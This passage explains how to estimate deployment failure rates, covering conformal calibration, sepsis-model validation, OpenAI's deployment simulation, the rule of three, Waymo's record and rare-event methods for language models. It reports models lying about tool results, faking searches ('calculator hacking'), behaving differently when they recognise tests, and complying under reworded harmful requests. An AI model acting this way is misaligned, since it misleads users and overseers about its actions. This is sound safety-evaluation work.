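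The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change. When a is below 0, the sets include every possible answer and are never wrong. When a is above 1, they are empty and always wrong. The updates therefore keep a between −γ and 1 + γ. Summing them shows that, if a starts at 10%, the average error rate over T cases differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ × T). With γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 cases, but 9 points after 1,000.

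A filter could let through a wave of attacks in March and block too much in April, yet still meet its target error rate on average. The operator also seldom learns the outcomes, since many harmful requests that get through are never reported. Later work has tried to shorten the period over which errors can accumulate. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance and, under a smoothness assumption, bounds short-term coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested its method on simulated data that changed suddenly after 250 cases. In one setting, coverage averaged 90.5% against a target of 90%, and the intervals were a quarter narrower than those of the best alternative using the same update rule.

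### A triage rule after base-rate correction

Base-rate correction and conformal prediction can each work as intended and still make a harmful rule together. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. They applied models built on one group of patients to another group, in which 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) had died. The rule released a patient without review if the prediction set contained only "survives", and sent everyone else to a clinician.

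The researchers split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time they used 31 patients to correct the scores, 31 to calibrate the conformal threshold and 61 to evaluate the decisions. The correction added a constant to the log odds of every score, so that the average score matched the death rate among the first 31. These are the results for a model based on clinical data:

| Rule | Share of patients sent to review | Share of patients who died that the rule released |
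|---|---|---|
| One threshold, uncorrected scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Correcting the scores changed overall coverage only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A hospital that tracked only coverage and workload would have seen a great improvement, even though the rule was releasing two in five of the patients who went on to die. The guarantee permits this because all the errors can fall on those patients. If they make up a share b of all patients, 90% overall coverage ensures coverage of only 1 − 0.10/b among them, or 56% here. Per 100 patients, the correction avoids about 57 reviews and releases about nine patients who will die. It reduces expected loss only if releasing one of these patients is less than about 6.5 times as bad as a review.

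Separate thresholds prevented most of these releases, but mainly by sending nearly every patient to review. At 90% coverage, this method can't release anyone unless the calibration set includes at least nine deaths, and sets of 31 patients had eight or fewer deaths about 77% of the time. With 55 calibration patients, the method still sent 84.5% of patients to review.

The correction isn't always the cause, because a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, had the same release rate before and after it, at 41% of those who died. All of these results come from 200 splits of the same small set of past patients, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere. But the 56% floor and the nine-death minimum follow from arithmetic and hold for any rule with the same base rate and coverage target.

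### Shift caused by the deployment

When a filter blocks a request, the user may reword it, so the requests that arrive after launch depend partly on where the operator sets the threshold. Researchers call this performativity. Reweighting old requests can't correct for it unless the operator knows how users will react.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose loosening the threshold in steps. The operator starts with a threshold that is certain to be safe, deploys it and collects labelled cases. The next threshold is the loosest one that satisfies

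loss at the new threshold on current cases + sampling margin + τ × change in threshold ≤ limit

The operator then collects new cases at the new threshold and repeats the calculation, stopping when the steps become small. The term with τ allows for users' reaction to the change. Suppose the limit is 30%, the sampling margin is 3% and τ is 1.4. If moving the threshold by 0.05 would give a loss of 20% on current cases, the total is 0.20 + 0.03 + (1.4 × 0.05) = 0.30, which meets the limit, so the operator can make the change.

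The guarantee holds only if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is how much the losses shift per unit of change in the threshold. Operators typically don't know this sensitivity, so they have to choose a cautious τ. In a simulation of automatic loan approval, applicants lowered their apparent risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get them approved. The method kept the error rate within its limit when τ was large enough, and for some smaller values. Attackers may be less predictable than these applicants. If one finds a wording that gets through and shares it, the loss jumps even though the threshold hasn't moved.

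### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released a model to alert American hospitals to patients at risk. Epic had built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

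In 2021 University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported and not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. MedCity News (2021) noted that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients.

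Some of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Epic responded in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would give fewer false positives. Raising the threshold reduces false positives for any model, but the response doesn't address the finding about AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

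In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had fine-tuned it. The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The alert threshold still didn't transfer between systems. The table shows the results at the score, out of 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

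| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Different base rates can't explain this. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate but a higher share of correct alerts than Michigan, because its false alarm rate was about a quarter of Michigan's. Correcting Michigan's scores for MetroHealth's base rate would therefore have given the wrong forecast. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, and the mix of the two varies between hospitals.

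The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Without a blood count, the model's scores aren't reliable in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts caught about 42% of the total. The burden of false alarms also depends on whether alerts are counted individually or once per patient. If they are counted individually, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

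The alerts may even have influenced which patients counted as having sepsis. The study counted a patient only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which makes the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which is mildly reassuring, but the old version had already been raising alerts at the same hospitals. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, and 95 had moved to the new one.

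### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a new model on requests that its predecessor received. OpenAI's version of this method is called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned. The share of replies with each problem served as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same graders on its real replies and compared the observed rates with the forecasts. They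 used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs of category and release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation overstates the forecasts' precision. Actual rates for the last release ran from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, and over such a wide range forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still correlate strongly. Expected loss is proportional to the rate, so an error in the forecast rate makes the estimated loss wrong by the same factor.

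The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the existing tests in 9.

An even simpler forecast is that each category's rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on a measure the researchers had chosen in advance was no better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would count as support). The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by definition in those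 categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

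In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation's forecast of the rate was 21 times too low, and the previous model's rate would have been much closer. For lying about tools, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. If every incident in all 20 categories caused the same loss, the simulation would have underestimated the total loss by 15%, and using the previous model's rates would have underestimated it by 17%. A developer that assigns a much larger loss to one category should look at the error for that category instead.

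To find out where the errors came from, the researchers made one more measurement. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment in the simulator, which splits each error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / forecast)

The first factor is the environment error. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference suggests a problem in the simulator, such as a search tool that behaves differently from the real one. The second factor is the prompt error, where the model and simulator are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel out. Most of the largest errors came from the environment, and with a perfect simulator the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling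 system different from the one ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed the difference.

The small prompt error is encouraging for a developer replacing one chat model with a similar one. It is weak evidence about a release that adds new tools or attracts new users, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to such releases. Their data also excluded business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attachments. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulator and replaced the forecasts in April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely in advance.

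Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because a coding agent may depend on files and services that have since changed. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only services. A second model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, chose the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulator lacked those resources, the figure was 11.6%.

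Replaying real conversations also reduces the shift that can occur when a model recognises a test and behaves differently. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. An operator with its own logs is in a stronger position because it can replay last month's requests through a candidate model, grade the replies and apply its own loss values to the failures, at least for failures more common than OpenAI's detection limit of about one in 200,000 messages.

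## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, can't measure failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, because a sample of practical size will probably contain none. Yet at that rate, a service that handles ten million messages a month would have about 50 failures a month. A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is often too high to be reassuring. Researchers have developed ways to estimate lower rates, either by making failures common and correcting for the change or by extrapolating from near misses.

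### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

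p ≈ 3 / n

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%, or 300 failures per million requests. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. One failure in the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

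The same formula gives the number of tests an operator needs. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 requests takes 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it occurs less than once in ten million takes 30 million. Whether such a limit is strict enough depends on the loss from each failure.

A developer who fixes a failure has to start counting again, because the earlier tests were of a different system. Repeated restarts make it more likely that a system passes by chance. If the fixes do nothing and the true failure rate stays at the limit, each full run still has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so after 14 runs the developer is more likely than not to have had at least one run without failures.

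The rule also fails when tests depend on each other. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails. The operator then has only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million requests. If the wording matters too, the bound is between 0.03% and 3%. For example, if tests of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the usual formula for clustered samples makes the 10,000 tests equivalent to about 920 independent ones, for a bound of about 0.33%. The operator can't estimate the correlation from tests with no failures, so they have to assume a value or use one from a similar system that did fail.

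A longer test doesn't help with the kinds of requests it leaves out. Suppose 0.1% of real requests are in a language that nobody on the test team speaks, so the test includes none of them. Every one of those requests could fail even though the test found no failures, which adds 1,000 possible failures per million requests to the original 300. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would cut the 300 to 30 but leave the 1,000 unchanged.

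### What 270 million miles of driving can show

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

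Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are better than human drivers. The last column of the table gives this distance for cars whose true rate is 20% lower than the human rate, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show an equal or lower rate | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
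|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, since most fleets safe enough to pass would have a death before driving that far. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show that their cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

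Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The published differences imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3. Chance can't explain this last gap, because the 95% upper bound on Waymo's expected count, given 3 crashes, is about 7.8, still 87% below 58.

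The record is therefore strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average human driver on the same streets, but it isn't enough to tell whether they cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. It doesn't report them separately, so the record may include deaths.

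The size of the improvement also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. It relies on police records, weighted towards the areas where the cars drive most and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. This makes it unlikely that Waymo's own choices produced the result. The study also found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven too little there for this to settle much.

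Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, on surface streets in cities with little snow, so they are weaker evidence about next year's version or about winter driving in Minneapolis.

To learn about deaths sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Starting from dangerous situations gives far more information per simulated mile than ordinary driving does. But these results don't give a death rate, because they don't measure how often the cars would meet such situations or cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

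### Making failures common and reweighting them

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from test cases that researchers deliberately chose to be unrepresentative. It uses the same kind of weights that correct a test set whose mix of requests differs from the mix in deployment.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. To estimate that probability, researchers take outputs from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and calculate

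estimated rate = average over the altered model's outputs of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

Suppose there is only one harmful answer, with a probability of 0.01% under the original model and 20% under the altered one. A sample of 500 outputs from the original would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. A sample of the same size from the altered model would contain about 100, each with a weight of 0.01/20 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the correct 0.01%.

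Real models can give many different harmful answers, and a few large weights can again make the estimate noisy. The estimate will also be too low if the original model can give a harmful answer that the altered model never gives. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces both problems by blending the two models' word probabilities. It then uses a tenth of the requests to choose the altered version that should give the least noisy estimates.

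The researchers tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct counting, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

The direct counts also show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it complied with 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each model had only a few attempts per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

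The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a direct count over 10,000 outputs would find only about one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues also left out requests where the count was zero. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

A larger difficulty is that the estimate applies to one exact wording. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to bypass the target model's safeguards. This often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. An estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will fail in deployment, where a few wordings may account for most of the failures.

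### Estimating rare behaviour without a model's weights

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that varies the prompts and requires only the model's replies. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The paper studies two kinds of failure that waste computing time, extremely long replies and almost endless repetition.

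For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the researchers wanted to know how often a reply reaches 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations on the prompts behind those replies, keeping only variations that also reached 878 tokens, and found that the longest tenth of this new group reached 1,719. The next threshold was 8,118. Among prompts above that threshold, 33.5% produced replies of at least 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the shares gives the estimate:

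0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This rate is about one in 3,000. The process took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such reply. In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% confidence interval. The researchers do not claim accuracy for events rarer than those they could check.

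The main weakness is the prompts. A program generates them by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary, and they don't resemble what users type. Changing the vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B had an estimated 54.5% chance of giving an overlong reply to prompts built from its own vocabulary, but 0.9% for prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts and warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

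### Extrapolating from near misses

Both sampling methods have to produce many failures to count them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that producing severe failures may itself be dangerous. The alternative is to measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate failures too rare to appear in tests by using each test request's probability of producing a harmful output. They rank the test requests by that probability, then forecast the highest probability among the requests in a much larger deployment.

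Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the worst has a failure probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). As the number of requests grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the number in the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by the same proportion.

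| Number of requests | Number in the exponent | Forecast probability for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The researchers convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies using a straight line. The upper tails of a broad class of distributions become approximately straight when plotted this way.

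Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test requests was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude and too low 72% of the time.

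The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude combines good forecasts with very bad ones. About 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of those errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

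An operator will usually care more about the chance of any failure than about the single worst request. If each request i has a probability p_i of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n independent requests is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The probability of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if each request is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, this probability is 63%. Forecasts of it from 1,000 test requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

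For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact harmful output, which is fast but misses outputs that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled repeatedly and checked for relevant content anywhere in the output. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request's probability would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed for this more realistic version.

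### When the tail is not a straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed why these forecasts fail. Chance variation in the test scores makes the standard forecast slightly too high on average. The tail may also curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare, high-risk kind of request. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The line fitted to the test then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

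Forecasts also seem to be too low on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to measure the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues generated the requests for each forecast from a single instruction, so those requests were probably more alike than real ones. That may be why their forecasts were too low only a third of the time.

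If common requests carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest risk scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This training can make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

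In the password task, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. In a simple navigation game with rare traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to play the game better cut it by about as much. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, leaving the typical error a little over half its original size. This improvement is useful but would still leave wide uncertainty about a rare failure.

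Training on a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy, since a model might learn to fail in ways the score doesn't detect. In the password task, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. When the researchers checked longer replies, a model with 4 billion parameters had revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 before training and in none afterwards. Even if the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the leak rate at about 37 per 100,000. The method also needs a large set of representative prompts for training, and the largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters.

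### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Rare-event estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the direction of the error matters. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous system, while an overestimate can delay a safe one or waste auditors' time. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that lets the evaluator set the balance. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

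∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is exactly zero, which often happens when a method finds no failures. Penalties based on the logarithm of the estimate would be infinite. The parameter α controls how heavily underestimates count. Ignoring ε, these are the penalties for estimates that are ten times too high or too low:

| α | Comparison of the two penalties |
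|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | The overestimate is penalised 100 times as heavily |
| 1.5 | The penalties are equal |
| 2 | The underestimate is penalised about 4.8 times as heavily |

Squared error is therefore a poor choice for safety work, because it hardly penalises a developer for reporting that a rare failure never happens.

Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on small models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. They suggest that auditors who want to be conservative about catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates.

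Adding a deliberate margin seems safer than relying on a method's tendency to overestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum note that an operator can add a margin to an accurate forecast but can't depend on an overestimate whose size varies from model to model. Choosing the margin is difficult because the operator needs to know how large the forecast's errors usually are for similar systems.

### Conditions that more samples cannot fix

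All these methods estimate a rate for a particular source of requests. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of requests, and Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the simulated deployment requests from the same source. An operator could get closer to real use by applying importance sampling to its own logged conversations, but none of these researchers estimated the rate of rare harmful outputs across ordinary traffic. Angell and colleagues leave that to future work, partly because ordinary prompts so rarely lead to failures that checking the estimates would take too many samples.

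Attackers make the problem harder because they choose their requests after seeing how the system responds. If a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, someone who can repeat it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. A forecast of the worst request is more relevant to attacks than an average rate, but it still covers only requests from the same source as the test.

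Errors by the automatic grader matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. In a million outputs, it will flag about 101, and on average fewer than one of those will be harmful, so the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. People can remove the false alarms by checking the flagged outputs, but to find the failures the grader missed, they would have to read the rest. If the grader misses 20% of failures, 10,000 tests without a flag give an upper bound of 375 failures per million requests instead of 300. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that graders don't detect, in which case graders could miss a much larger share of failures than they do in checks on known examples.

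Finally, each estimate covers only failures that someone has defined. Importance sampling needs a grader for the harmful behaviour, and extrapolation needs a risk score. In driving, police and hospitals record injuries whatever caused them, so Waymo's crash counts include failures its engineers never thought of. Many harms from language models leave no such record. If a model gives a user subtly bad medical advice, the user and the operator may never connect the advice with the result.

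## Deciding when a failure could be catastrophic

The greater the loss from a failure, the more it matters that nobody can measure how rare the failure is. Suppose one kind of harmful request could cause a loss of 1,000,000 if it got past the invented filter, where a wrongful block counts as a loss of 1. After 10,000 tests without such a failure, the rule of three bounds the expected loss from this kind of request at 3/10,000 × 1,000,000, or 300 per request, while the expected loss from all the filter's ordinary errors together is 0.0388. Lowering the bound to 0.0388 would take 3 × 1,000,000 / 0.0388, or about 77 million tests without a failure, which is more than six years of the filter's traffic.

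Even a tiny rate of catastrophic failure outweighs most of what evaluators measure. Halving the filter's ordinary losses would save 0.0194 per request, but the gain would disappear if the probability of the catastrophe rose by one in 50 million.

### The average of the worst cases

Expected loss treats a small certain loss and a huge improbable one as equal if their averages match. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them. It is the average loss over the worst share of cases, where the analyst chooses the share:

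CVaR at 1% = expected loss from the worst 1% of cases / 0.01

A system that loses 1,000,000 with probability one in a million, and nothing otherwise, has a mean loss of 1. The worst 1% of cases include the entire loss, so the CVaR is 1 / 0.01 = 100. A system that loses exactly 2 on every request has a mean and a CVaR of 2. Someone minimising expected loss would choose the first system, but someone minimising CVaR would choose the second.

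CVaR needs the same inputs as the mean, so it doesn't make the probability easier to estimate. CVaR also depends on whether losses are measured per request or over a longer period. Over a year of 12 million requests, the first system would average 12 catastrophes, and the worst 1% of years would average about 22 if the failures were independent. The yearly CVaR is therefore less than twice the mean, compared with 100 times the mean per request. An operator should choose the period over which it would have to absorb the losses, such as a financial year.

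### Heavy-tailed losses

The figure of 1,000,000 is also a guess, and past incidents may be a poor basis for estimating it. Severity is heavy-tailed when very large losses are rare but still make up much of the average. Suppose 90% of incidents cause a loss of 1, 9% a loss of 10 and 0.9% a loss of 100. Each further loss is ten times as large and a tenth as common, up to 100,000, and the remaining one incident in a million causes a loss of 1,000,000. The first six levels each add 0.9 to the average and the last adds 1, so the true average is 6.4.

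An operator that has recorded 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of having seen none with a loss of 1,000 or more. Its observed average loss will then usually be near 2.7, less than half the true average. In the other 10% of cases, the observed average will be about 11 or higher, which is too high. If losses followed the same pattern with no upper limit, each further level of loss would add another 0.9 to the true average, making it infinite, and the observed average would tend to rise for as long as the operator kept records.

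Finding out what limits the largest loss, or imposing a limit, is quicker than collecting more incident data. If an AI agent can make payments but the bank rejects any above 1,000, the worst single payment costs 1,000, and the number of clean tests needed falls from 77 million to about 77,000. The limit has to cover repeated payments too, since a thousand payments of 1,000 would cost as much as one catastrophe.

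### Life-critical software

In the early 1990s, engineers argued about whether testing could show that aircraft software was reliable enough. A common target was at most one failure that could bring down an airliner per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could avoid testing on this scale.

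They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. The same objection applies to an AI system with several layers of safeguards, if one unusual request can defeat them all.

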